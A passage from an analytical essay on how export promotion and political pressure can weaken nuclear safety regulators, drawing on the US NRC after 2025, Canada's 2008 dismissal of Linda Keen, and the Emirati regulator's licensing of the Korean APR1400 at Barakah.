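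No minister does this calculation, and p, the chance of an accident, would be the hardest number to estimate. The manufacturer usually knows the most about it. If its engineers persuaded the regulator that p was 0.3 percent, the expected loss in the first row would fall to $183 million, and even a state that valued foreigners fully would deliver. A regulator that cannot run its own tests on the steel has little basis for disputing the estimate.

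### When strict regulation sells exports

Some people would say that export promotion should make a government more careful about safety rather than less, because a government that wants to sell reactors for decades has a lot to lose from one bad accident. A strict regulator may also help to win orders. A foreign buyer usually can't test a pressure vessel before signing the contract, but it can find out whether the exporter's regulator ever refuses anything, and approval from a regulator that never does is worth little. If this is right, a government that cares about exports should want a regulator that it cannot overrule.

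This is a version of the credible commitment argument, which holds that a government can make its promises more believable by giving up the power to break them. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, selling and enforcing would then be complementary tasks. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, offers credible commitment as one explanation for why Western European governments gave regulators legal independence, the other being that governments feared their successors would reverse their policies.

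The argument holds in the third row of the table, where the home state gives no weight to foreigners but still stops the vessel, only to protect its sales. But even if investigators were certain to trace the accident, the sales at risk would have to exceed $19 billion. With $25 billion at risk, the chance of tracing it would have to be above 76 percent. A manufacturer with many likely customers might meet these conditions, especially where accidents lead to open and competent investigations. These conditions are much less likely to hold for a company selling the last few units of an old design, or where the manufacturer can plausibly blame the operators.

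For enforcement to protect future sales, buyers must also care about the regulator's record. A government that chooses a supplier for its cheap loans or to strengthen an alliance may buy again whatever the regulator did. Buyers can learn little about their own vessel from a strict record at home if the regulator does not check exports. If the accident happened twenty years after delivery, and the state discounted future losses at 5 percent a year, the $260 million in the third row would be worth about $98 million today. The ministers who approved the shipment would probably have left office by the time of the accident.

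The argument for strictness is weaker still for publishing defects. In the third row, stopping the vessel is only $60 million cheaper than delivering it. If news of the defect would cost the exporter more than that in cancelled orders, the state does best to repair the vessel quietly, or to deliver it if the repair can't be kept quiet. If a regulator published defects routinely, each announcement would probably do less damage because customers would be used to them. But the first announcement is likely to be the most expensive, which makes it hard for a regulator to start publishing routinely.

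### Do agencies with several jobs regulate worse?

In his doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) tested whether agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse. He compared 144 US federal agencies using grades that the White House budget office gave to government programmes from 2002 to 2008. He used the part of each grade that measured, on a scale of 0 to 100, whether a programme had achieved its goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about 9.5 points after he controlled for agencies' funding and political leanings, and it was about the same when he compared agencies within the same department.

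These agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0, against 48.2 for their non-regulatory programmes, which suggests that the agencies were not sacrificing regulation to their other work. They seem to have done both jobs badly, which Biber's theory would not predict unless the two kinds of work were equally hard to measure. Confusion may be part of the reason. In staff surveys, about 29 percent of employees at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere.

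The grades are limited evidence. The budget office was part of President George W. Bush's administration, and agencies with more conservative reputations scored noticeably higher, though Carrigan allowed for this. A regulator could also score well by meeting undemanding goals. Most importantly for exports, Carrigan counted a regulator as combining functions if it also ran any non-regulatory programme, such as research or grants. His figures therefore show a drawback of combining functions in general, but provide little evidence about the particular danger of promoting the industry one regulates.

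Carrigan's case study of the Minerals Management Service comes closer to that danger. The agency leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety, until the government broke it up after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A GW Regulatory Studies Center review of his 2017 book reports that the agency kept revenue collection apart from safety oversight, and that this mainly hurt revenue collection. The leasing staff, however, worked closely with the safety staff. Carrigan traced any neglect of safety to political and public pressure for more drilling during the agency's last fifteen years. That pressure, he argued, reached the safety staff through their ties to leasing. If he is right, separating the leasing and safety staff would have closed one route for the pressure but not reduced it.

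### How to prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that anyone who alleges capture should set out an account of the public interest that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They should also show that the industry deliberately sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence that a company benefited from a regulator's decisions is therefore not enough. Carpenter and Moss criticise Stigler for inferring a rule's purpose from who gained by it, since almost any rule benefits somebody.

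Few cases would meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to restrict entry to the airline industry, and they have doubts about even that case. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is.

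When the technology is exported, they also disagree about who counts as the public. The state in the second row of the table delivers a dangerous vessel because it gives no weight to foreigners. If the public means only the state's own citizens, the decision serves the public interest and is not capture. If the public includes the foreigners living near the plant, the decision is plainly a failure, but it is capture only if the company brought it about. An inquiry could therefore clear a regulator of capture without showing that it protected anyone abroad.

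### Does legal independence work in practice?

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether formal independence goes with independence in practice. They collected the career dates of 321 chief executives at 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries. They measured independence in practice by combining how often chief executives changed within six months of a change of government with their overall turnover rate. They found that formal independence, measured by each agency's legal protections, was an important determinant of independence in practice. The rule of law and the number of veto players (actors, such as coalition partners, who must agree before the government can act) also mattered.

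Turnover is an indirect measure of independence, because a chief executive who always obeys ministers may keep the job for years. Hanretty and Koop replied that very long tenures were rare. Only 26 of the chief executives served twelve years or more, and 18 of those worked at agencies where no change of government had led to a prompt replacement. Their index of legal protections gave little weight to who funds an agency or controls its budget, so the result is weaker evidence about money than about appointments. The seven sectors they covered included medicines and energy, but not nuclear safety or aviation.

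An average relationship also allows many exceptions. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for practical independence from politicians or the regulated industry. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, add that what staff do after leaving can matter as much as the law, for example if they often move between the regulator and more political agencies.

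Hanretty and Koop measured independence from politicians only. A regulator might become less dependent on ministers by becoming more dependent on the industry, or the reverse. Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, argued that an agency cannot serve both politicians and the companies it regulates, so one that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly independent of the companies. That argument depends on politicians and companies wanting different things. When a government is promoting an exporter, both want the delivery to go ahead, so the regulator cannot use the support of one to resist the other.

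Something similar can happen when a regulator confronts companies the state used to own. Hanretty and Koop describe how the chairman of Portugal's competition authority, Abel Mateus, quarrelled with ministers over his aggressive action against formerly state-owned utilities. The government waited for his term to end and did not reappoint him, so it did not have to dismiss him.

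## Pressure through dismissals, budgets and licensing deadlines

Portugal's government changed the competition authority's later decisions by letting Abel Mateus's term run out, without giving an order in any of them. Governments can put stronger pressure on a regulator by dismissing its leaders, shrinking its staff, setting deadlines for its reviews, rewriting its rules or taking a financial interest in the company it regulates. In the case of the weak pressure vessel, no minister would have to call the inspector, because the only metallurgist able to test the steel might have retired early, or the head of the agency might fear losing the job for the same reason as the last one.

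Since 2025 the US government has used all of these methods on the NRC or the industry it regulates. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it, he accused the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks without considering the downsides of doing so, and promised "lasting American dominance in the global nuclear energy market".

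Trump set the export goals in a second order signed the same day, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). He told the State Department to "aggressively pursue" at least 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements, which open foreign markets to American reactor companies, by January 2029. He also asked for plans to increase export finance, send trade missions and match the lobbying that rival governments do for their own companies. The NRC has almost no part in this export promotion.

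### Appointment and dismissal

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken out about the importance of the NRC's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The President's team said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", and the White House press office later wrote that a president can fire commissioners like any other appointee. In these statements, they did not accuse Hanson of any of the failings for which the NRC's statute permits removal.

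The dismissal removed one of five votes. It may have affected the other commissioners more, since they now know that open disagreement can get them dismissed. This would be very hard to prove, because a commissioner who quietly drops an objection leaves no record of it. A president can also get the same votes without frightening anyone, by appointing people who already favour faster licensing. The commission was back to five members by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Trump replaced its chairman, David Wright, with Ho Nieh.

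Some officials elsewhere in the government expected the NRC to obey them. In the summer of 2025 the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, held a meeting at its Idaho laboratory. The meeting's leader was Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. Records that ProPublica reviewed show that he told the group to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". Cohen later visited the NRC with other DOGE staff and handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor start-up that NRC staff were supposed to monitor. That November he became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy.

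Cohen's remark is good evidence of what a promoter of nuclear power expected from the regulator, but it does not prove that the NRC followed an instruction in any particular case. The closest thing to inside testimony comes from an NRC lawyer who briefed some of the new arrivals and then decided to resign. The lawyer told ProPublica that the new arrivals talked about approving reactors quickly and did not seem to care much about the rules.

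A year after Hanson's dismissal, the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* made such removals much easier to defend. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired her because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, even though the law protected FTC members from removal in the same words it uses for NRC members. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

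Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who answers to the voters and cannot answer for officials he cannot remove. He added that agencies independent of the President often become more subservient to Congress. On this view, an independent regulator weakens democratic control. The argument offers little to people living near an exported reactor, most of whom cannot vote for the President.

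The Court decided only the FTC's case and left open whether some bodies, such as the Federal Reserve, might be different. But in her dissent Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the NRC among the agencies whose protections against removal are now in doubt, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says similar provisions at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing". The Court's reasoning seems to apply to the NRC, which writes binding rules, grants licences and penalises violations. Its commissioners still have five-year terms, but these would not protect them if the President could remove them at will.

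### Staff and money

More than 400 people left the NRC after Trump took office in January 2025, by ProPublica's count. The agency hired nearly 60 people in the first year of his administration, compared with nearly 350 in President Biden's last year. Losses were especially heavy among the reactor and materials safety teams and among staff with ten or more years' service. Some of the staff reduction was deliberate, since Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to shrink its workforce, though it allowed some functions to grow, including the licensing of new reactors.

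Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts, as FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A new engineer can check that an applicant has done the required calculation, but it often takes an experienced one to suspect that it was the wrong calculation. A later government could restore the money in one budget, but rebuilding the lost experience could take ten years.

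The effect also depends on the workload. Suppose, for illustration, that a review team loses 15 percent of its staff while applications rise by half. Each application then gets 57 percent of the hours it used to get. Better software or more standard designs might make up the difference, as the order's supporters hope, but otherwise reviewers must examine less of each application.

The NRC has also considered inspecting operating plants less. A March 2026 CNN article by Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another meltdown*, described an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent. Hours would fall by 56 percent for emergency preparedness, 48 percent for security, 38 percent for radiation protection and 30 percent for reactor safety. The inspectors stationed permanently at each plant would stay. When the article appeared, the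 plan still needed the commissioners' approval.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts in a video to staff. He argued that plants had largely taken charge of security, radiation protection and emergency planning, and that inspections in these areas found little. An NRC spokesman added that performance had improved steadily since 2018 and that the agency could adjust the hours again if performance declined. An NRC employee who spoke anonymously to Nilsen replied that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. The employee did not expect the cuts to lead to a major accident, but thought some problems would go unnoticed.

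A weakness in Groom's argument is that few findings may mean either that the inspections are unnecessary or that plants behave well because they expect inspectors. The record so far is not enough to tell which is true, because inspections continued throughout. Cutting inspection hours at some plants first and comparing them with the rest would give a better answer. The question also matters to foreign regulators, because inspectors who spend fewer hours inspecting will have less operating experience to share with them.

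### Deadlines

Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to adopt rules that give it at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The clock starts at the first required step and should stop only for a failure by the applicant. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which Trump blamed for drawing out reviews. The order enforces the deadlines by capping these fees, so the NRC stops collecting them when a review runs over.

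Suppose that in the seventeenth month, tests at another plant reveal an unforeseen kind of cracking, and finding out whether it affects the new design would take six months. The deadline still stands because the applicant has not failed at anything. The commission can refuse the licence, approve it, or approve it on condition that somebody answers the question later. A refusal would also meet the deadline, but refusing a project that the President wants over an unanswered question takes more courage than asking for six more months. The Atomic Energy Commission chose a conditional approval for the Lake Erie reactor in 1956.

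Deadlines are useful because a regulator without one can avoid a hard decision for years by requesting more information, and the applicant pays for each request. A deadline becomes dangerous when it can't be extended to examine a new safety question, particularly at an agency that is losing reviewers.

### Rewritten rules

Trump also ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The agency had to propose the new rules by February 23, 2026, as the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) calculated, and finish them nine months later. It also had to consult DOGE and the White House budget office. According to Nilsen, the budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, a review the NRC was previously free of. This gives the White House influence over every future licence without any record of it in the individual licence files.

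Under the order, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", and the agency must consider its benefits for the economy and national security alongside safety. Trump cited a 2024 Act in which Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. His order goes further and restores part of the dual mandate that Congress ended in 1974, although the NRC still does not have to sell or run reactors.

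The order calls for "stringent thresholds" before the NRC may demand changes to a design once construction has begun. This would matter a great deal to an inspector with a suspect vessel, because manufacturing defects often come to light then. The order also cuts the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that doubted the Lake Erie reactor, to the legal minimum and limits its reviews to issues that are truly novel or noteworthy.

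The first major change to the reactor rules, made in 2026, lets applicants for commercial licences reuse data and analysis from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested. Trump had wanted the NRC to review only the risks that were new to the commercial use of such a design, not those the two departments had already addressed. The final rule seems more cautious. FedScoop reports that the NRC said that nothing in the rule lets the agency "forego an independent review", and that it added a passage confirming that the safety requirements stay the same.

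The NRC received nearly 140 distinct comments on the rule. Supporters, including Valar Atomics and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the old route slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, warned that military data might be classified and that the two departments accept different levels of risk. Reusing a sound test is sensible because repeating it would make nobody safer. But the Energy Department also promotes and finances reactors, so the NRC needs enough of its own experts to recognize when a test was too easy. The staff departures therefore make this rule riskier than it would have been in 2024.

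Britain has put gentler pressure on its regulators. The Deregulation Act 2015 requires many of them, including the Health and Safety Executive, to consider the desirability of promoting economic growth and the importance of acting only when necessary and proportionately. Under official guidance, this growth duty does not override their duties to protect people. A regulator could hold back the weak vessel and still comply if it showed that it had considered the cost of delay.

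How much such a duty influences regulators probably depends on what else ministers do. In January 2025 the British government, which had been asking regulators for ideas to promote growth, pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chairman of its competition authority. A former head of Amazon's British business replaced him as interim chairman. The authority does not regulate safety, but the heads of agencies that do could conclude that they too might be removed if ministers thought they were hindering growth.

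### A share in Westinghouse

In 2025 the Commerce Department also agreed to take a financial interest in Westinghouse, the company that sold the Philippines its reactor. Under terms announced by Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer that owns 49 percent of Westinghouse, the government would arrange financing for at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors in the United States and "facilitate the permitting and approvals". It would become entitled to 20 percent of any cash Westinghouse paid its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion, but only after making a final investment decision and signing definitive agreements for the reactors.

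If the right vests by January 2029 and Westinghouse looks likely to be worth at least $30 billion on the stock market, the government can also require the company to go public. The right would then become a five-year warrant for shares worth 20 percent of the company's value above $17.5 billion. The shares would be worth $2.5 billion if the company were valued at $30 billion, $6.5 billion if it were valued at $50 billion, and nothing if it were valued at $17.5 billion or less.

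The formula gives the government a slight incentive to favour risk. If hurrying its orders gave Westinghouse an even chance of being worth $45 billion or $15 billion, the average would still be $30 billion, but the government's expected share would rise from $2.5 billion to $2.75 billion, because it loses nothing further once the value falls below $17.5 billion. The government's other interests favour caution, since it loses money as a lender if reactor projects fail.

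The promise to help with approvals is more troubling than the money. New American reactors need licences from the NRC, which is supposed to decide on safety grounds alone, yet another part of the government has promised a company help with those decisions. Cameco's chief executive, Tim Gitzel, expected the deal to give the government the right incentives to use its "financial, regulatory, policy and diplomatic support". That was a company's hope, not an instruction to the NRC. But the President can probably now dismiss any commissioner who disappoints his administration, which would collect the money.

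The deal had moved forward by December 2026 but was not complete. In June, Westinghouse announced a conditional $17.5 billion commitment from the Energy Department to finance parts for up to ten of its AP1000 reactors. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in July, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse* (2026). As of December 4, the offering had not yet been priced, according to finanzen.at's *Westinghouse Is Heading for an IPO* (2026). Cameco counted 91 potential AP1000s worldwide, including three in Poland and two each in Bulgaria and Ukraine.

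South Korea may pay for some of the American reactors. *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that a $120 billion framework from the autumn covers six AP1000s and two Korean reactors in the United States, and a minority stake in Westinghouse for Korean companies. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2026), in an article on the funding talks with Seoul, describes the framework as non-binding. A conditional loan and a non-binding framework do not by themselves meet the test for vesting. The U.S. government's reward still depends on orders for the reactors, so it has a strong reason to want the approvals soon.

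### The case for a faster regulator

Nieh has answered the charge that the NRC is losing its independence. "Independence does not mean isolation," he told an energy conference in June 2026, adding that the agency was not cutting itself off from the country's needs and interests. Acharya (2026), in *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, reports that Nieh described the NRC as aligned with the administration on speed but insisted that its safety mission was intact. Crowell, the commissioner who complained about the loss of senior staff, had used the same phrase in March. Congress told the NRC to work efficiently, and a regulator does not give up its independence by obeying a statute.

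Slow licensing can also do harm. According to Trump's order, the government authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two of those authorised later have gone into operation. If a coal plant runs for five more years because a reactor is late, a regulator that counts only nuclear hazards will not count the deaths caused by the plant's smoke. It is uncertain how much of the delay the NRC caused. Some experts in ProPublica's account blame the difficulty of financing projects that cost billions of dollars.

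Even if the order's supporters are right about these costs, Congress or the Energy Department could weigh them after the NRC has reported on safety alone. If the NRC weighs them itself, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its approval means that the steel is sound or that the country needs the power. This is a particular problem for an importing state, which gets the steel but little of the benefit to the American economy.

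The NRC was already getting faster under its old rules. A law firm's article on Mondaq, a legal news site, lists several decisions that came sooner than expected, including a construction permit for TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company. It also reports that Nieh defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning that construction has started on projects the NRC licensed. Construction starts are easy to count, and Biber argues that easily counted goals can draw an agency's effort away from safety.

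The evidence so far shows that the NRC has lost capacity and legal protection. The departures and the dismissal have happened, but the cut in inspections was still a proposal when CNN described it. The NRC is not publicly known to have licensed an unsafe reactor or ignored a known defect since 2025. A quick approval is not evidence that it did, since a good application and a competent team would also lead to quick approval. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because most reactors that the NRC licenses now will start up in the 2030s, and an agency with fewer experienced reviewers is also less likely to discover its own mistakes. Better evidence that safety has suffered would be a written objection from the safety staff that the commissioners overrode without an answer, or a defect that an inspection under the old schedule would have caught.

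### A dismissal in Canada

Canada's government removed the head of its nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, after a decision about a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The reactor made a large share of the world's medical isotopes, the radioactive materials that hospitals use in scans. The federal government owned the reactor's operator, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which also sold power reactors abroad. In November 2007, during a maintenance shutdown, the Commission's staff found that AECL had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply able to survive an earthquake. The Commission considered the connection a condition of the reactor's licence.

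The reactor stayed shut, and hospitals began to run short of isotopes. In December Parliament passed an emergency law that let AECL run the reactor for 120 days without the upgrade. Two weeks later Gary Lunn, the minister responsible for both AECL and the Commission, wrote to the Commission's president, Linda Keen, questioning her judgement and warning that he might seek her removal. The government dismissed her as president late on January 15, 2008, hours before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee.

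The emergency law had already restarted the reactor, so dismissing Keen could affect only later decisions. Parliament had overruled the Commission in public, for a stated reason and a limited time, and voters could judge whether the isotopes were worth the risk. The pressure from the dismissal had no such limits, because Keen's successor would know that a shutdown could lead to dismissal, whether the next dispute concerned isotopes or a reactor that AECL wanted to sell.

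Ministers gave the isotope shortage, which was real, as their reason for removing Keen as president. There is no good evidence that they were thinking about exports, although the state owned the exporter. Keen at first kept her seat as an ordinary member of the Commission, which the law protected more strongly, and she challenged her removal in court. In 2009 the Federal Court ruled against her because she had held the presidency at the government's pleasure.

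## The home licence as a selling point, and the importing country's own checks

Ministers who weaken a nuclear regulator may also make its approval less useful to their exporters. A country buying its first reactor has few people able to judge the design, so it looks for evidence that a competent regulator has already approved it. It may insist on a reference plant, which is a licensed plant of the same design, usually in the exporter's country. Or it may ask for a design certification, in which a regulator approves the design without permitting construction at a particular site.

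### A sale that ran ahead of its reference plant

The ruler of Abu Dhabi established the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) by decree on December 23, 2009. Four days later, ENEC chose a South Korean group led by Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), a utility majority-owned by the Korean state, to build four reactors at Barakah on the Gulf coast. According to MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry*, the contract was worth $18.6 billion, about half of what the French state-owned company Areva had reportedly asked. South Korea's president, Lee Myung-bak, was said to have won the deal with a last-minute phone call to the crown prince, and he presided at the groundbreaking in March 2011.

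The reactor was the APR1400, which Korean engineers had developed from an American design. Christer Viktorsson, the head of the Emirati regulator, told a 2017 panel that his government had wanted a design that was licensed by a recognised regulator and already running (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear regulators debate new challenges*). In 2009 the APR1400 had the licence but was not yet running. Construction of the first one, Shin Kori 3, had begun only 14 months before the sale. It was due to open in 2013, which would have given the Emirati operators several years to learn from it before their own plant started in 2017.

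To cover the gap, the Korean side promised that the reference plant would be running by the end of September 2015, including a grace period, according to *韓国の原子力開発* (中杉, 2016), a survey published by Japan's nuclear industry association. An export contract thus depended on a start date that only the Korean regulator could approve. Further sales were also at stake, because the government hoped to sell 80 reactors abroad by 2030, for about $400 billion.

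Then the work at Shin Kori fell behind because of problems with building transmission towers and control cables that did not perform well enough. At the time, investigators were finding forged certificates at other Korean plants. Korean newspapers and members of parliament asked whether the promise to the Emirates would come before local people's interests and nuclear safety. World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* gave 2015 as the new opening date.

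The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, Korea's licensing authority, issued the operating licence in late October 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *First Korean APR-1400 enters commercial operation*. This was about a month after the promised date, and commercial operation began in December 2016. The delay is weak evidence that the commission did not simply work to the sales timetable, because the cables had to be replaced anyway, during a public scandal, and a regulator can rush and still miss a deadline by a month. It would be more useful to know whether the commission left open any question that it would normally have settled before issuing the licence.

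The wish to export may also have influenced the design. Park Jong-woon, a former manager at KEPCO and its nuclear subsidiary, told MIT Technology Review that the subsidiary added safety features after the Chernobyl accident, then removed most of them, including an extra containment wall, because they would have made the APR1400 too expensive for foreign customers. Areva's chief executive, Anne Lauvergeon, compared the Korean reactor to a car without airbags and seat belts. Both accounts call for some caution, because Park had left the industry in the early 2000s and Lauvergeon had just lost the contract. A regulator may also properly license a cheaper design that meets its rules, but a buyer who relies on the licence alone will not find out what the designers left out to lower the price.

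### What the Emirati regulator took on trust

The Emirati regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), was established only three months before the contract. ENEC's application to build the first two reactors included a 9,000-page safety analysis, and about 30 of FANR's technical staff reviewed the application. FANR also hired three groups of consultants, most of them American and European, and the review eventually involved 200 people.

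FANR decided section by section whether to rely on the work of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), the expert body that had reviewed the reference plant. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) sets out the rules. FANR would adopt the Korean review of a section only if all of these conditions held:

1. ENEC's documents were complete enough for FANR to judge the remaining points.
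2. Korean requirements were consistent with FANR's own and met them.
3. KINS had clearly explained the technical basis of its review.
4. The design had not changed from the reference plant in a way that mattered much for safety.
5. Nor had the way the plant would be operated.

FANR independently examined any section that failed one of these conditions or that involved important new technology, new findings since the Korean approval, a large share of the plant's total risk, or circumstances specific to the Emirates. Under the plan approved in December 2010, FANR would adopt the Korean review for about 60 percent of the sections and do its own for the rest.

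Local conditions required changes to the Korean design. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported in 2012 that the Gulf's warm water required a larger condenser and more powerful emergency generators. The Emirati grid runs at 50 hertz instead of Korea's 60, which changed the turbine speed and the specifications of the pumps that cool the reactor. Engineers added sand filters to the ventilation. FANR's rules also required the plant to withstand the impact of a large airliner, so the containment walls are thicker than in the original design.

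FANR questioned the Korean work, sending 1,100 requests for information to the Korean regulator and 1,600 to ENEC. Its reviewers concluded that some of the reference plant's data on how equipment and its supports would respond to an earthquake were insufficient. They also complained of missing information, inconsistent data and poorly validated computer codes in the analysis of severe accidents. FANR nevertheless allowed construction in July 2012, after an 18-month review, and left these matters to be settled during construction. It published only the executive summary of its 2,500-page evaluation, and did not state there how much of the review relied on KINS.

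In the example of the weak pressure vessel, FANR's most useful power was over manufacturing. In July 2010, more than five months before ENEC applied to build the plant, FANR licensed it to commission the manufacture of the reactor vessels and other slow-to-make parts, on condition that inspectors could enter the factories. FANR's inspectors then visited the manufacturer, Doosan, in Korea with colleagues from KINS. Viktorsson (2012), in *FANR Licencing/Inspection of the Construction of a Nuclear Facility in the UAE*, listed three inspections of suppliers that year, which had produced 19 findings by October. FANR judged most of its findings that year to have little effect on safety. An importing state's own inspectors can therefore examine reactor parts before they ship, even if the state has never regulated a reactor. The drawback of starting early was that a design fault would have been expensive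 to correct once manufacturing had begun.

FANR depended on KINS for inspection support and training as well as for reviews. The IAEA team, which included one KINS expert among its 13 members, noticed a case in which KINS appeared to be providing a service to ENEC, the company FANR was licensing. The team warned FANR to watch for conflicts of interest.

FANR showed the most resolve over the operating licence. In May 2017, when the first reactor was almost complete, Chung and De Clercq's *UAE delays launch of first nuclear power reactor* cited a source who said FANR was not ready to license the operator because Shin Kori 3 had started so late, and wanted to wait "regardless of the construction schedule". ENEC attributed the delay to further assessments, operator training and lessons from Shin Kori 3, according to NucNet's *UAE regulator conducting rigorous and stringent reviews* (2020). FANR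 granted the licence in February 2020, after carrying out more than 185 inspections and asking for about 2,000 more pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*.

FANR thus kept a finished reactor idle even though the state owned the customer, but the circumstances were favourable. The same source told Chung and De Clercq that low oil prices had made the electricity less urgent, and KEPCO had to keep its workforce in the country longer at its own expense. A poorer government facing power cuts would have found the wait much harder to accept.

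### An American certificate

KEPCO and its subsidiary also applied for NRC approval in September 2013 and submitted a revised application in December 2014, which the NRC accepted for full review the following March, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC set to certify APR-1400 reactor design*. The NRC's (2019) certification rule was due to take effect on September 19, 2019, nearly ten years after the Emirati sale. No American utility had ordered an APR1400 by then, so the certificate's immediate use was to reassure buyers elsewhere. The two Korean reactors in the 2026 framework between Washington and Seoul could be the first to use the certificate in the United States.

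In a fact sheet on safety, ENEC says that the regulators of South Korea, the Emirates and the United States have all certified the design. These approvals were not fully independent of one another. FANR planned to adopt Korean conclusions on more than half of the sections, based its review instructions on the NRC's and hired firms that also advised the NRC. The Korean designers had started from an American reactor that the NRC had already certified. The NRC's own review of the APR1400 probably adds the most, but it covered the standard design without the changes made for the Gulf, and it did not cover the manufacture of any particular vessel.

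### When embassies borrow the regulator's name

Foreign trust in a regulator helps exporters even when the regulator takes no part in a sale. Reuters' *NRC a policeman or salesman?* (Berkowitz and Rampton, 2011) describes American diplomatic cables from 2006 to early 2010 that WikiLeaks obtained. In January 2009 the American embassy in Kuala Lumpur reported that Malaysia preferred contractors the NRC had already approved, and noted that this put American companies in a favourable position.

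In late 2009, when Italy was planning up to ten new plants, the US embassy there co-sponsored a public forum. NRC commissioner Dale Klein was the main speaker, and American companies were on the panel. The embassy reported that his visit had given those companies "additional support". The US embassy in South Africa helped with a workshop on engineering standards at which NRC officials spoke. According to a cable, the workshop's unofficial purpose was to support Westinghouse's bid against Areva. When Vietnamese officials told Jeffrey Merrifield, another commissioner, that French and Japanese companies had already approached them, he replied that they should expect to hear from General Electric and Westinghouse too.

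Margie Doane, who directed the NRC's international programmes, declined to discuss the cables but said that NRC staff accepted only invitations that let them press for strong safety regulation, and that this had nothing to do with whether a country bought American technology. Klein said he had never recommended one reactor over another. Henry Sokolski, an expert on nuclear proliferation, objected that the NRC had been created to get away from even the appearance of promotion.

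Doane had a good reason for sending people abroad, since a country is easiest to influence before it has chosen a reactor or written its rules. None of the cables that Reuters described shows the NRC changing a safety decision to help a sale. The risk is that, after an embassy has spent years telling foreign governments that NRC approval means a reactor is safe, suspending that approval becomes a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. The NRC could keep more distance by refusing to speak at events alongside vendors, but it would then have fewer chances to talk about safety.

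### Three regulators and one design fault

On November 2, 2009, eight weeks before Areva lost the Emirati contract, the regulators of Britain, Finland and France publicly criticised the company's main product, a large reactor called the EPR. A plant's safety systems, which take over when something goes wrong, should be independent of the control systems that run it in normal conditions, so that one failure cannot disable both. The *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), which the French regulator, ASN, published with the other two, said the original design did not comply with this principle because the systems had too many complicated connections.

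The importing states raised the problem first. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Finnish regulator, STUK, asked questions about the EPR in December 2008. Britain's Health and Safety Executive made the problem a formal issue in its letter of April 16, 2009, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, and the French regulator followed in October. A buyer who relied on the home regulator alone would have heard of the fault later, or perhaps not at all.

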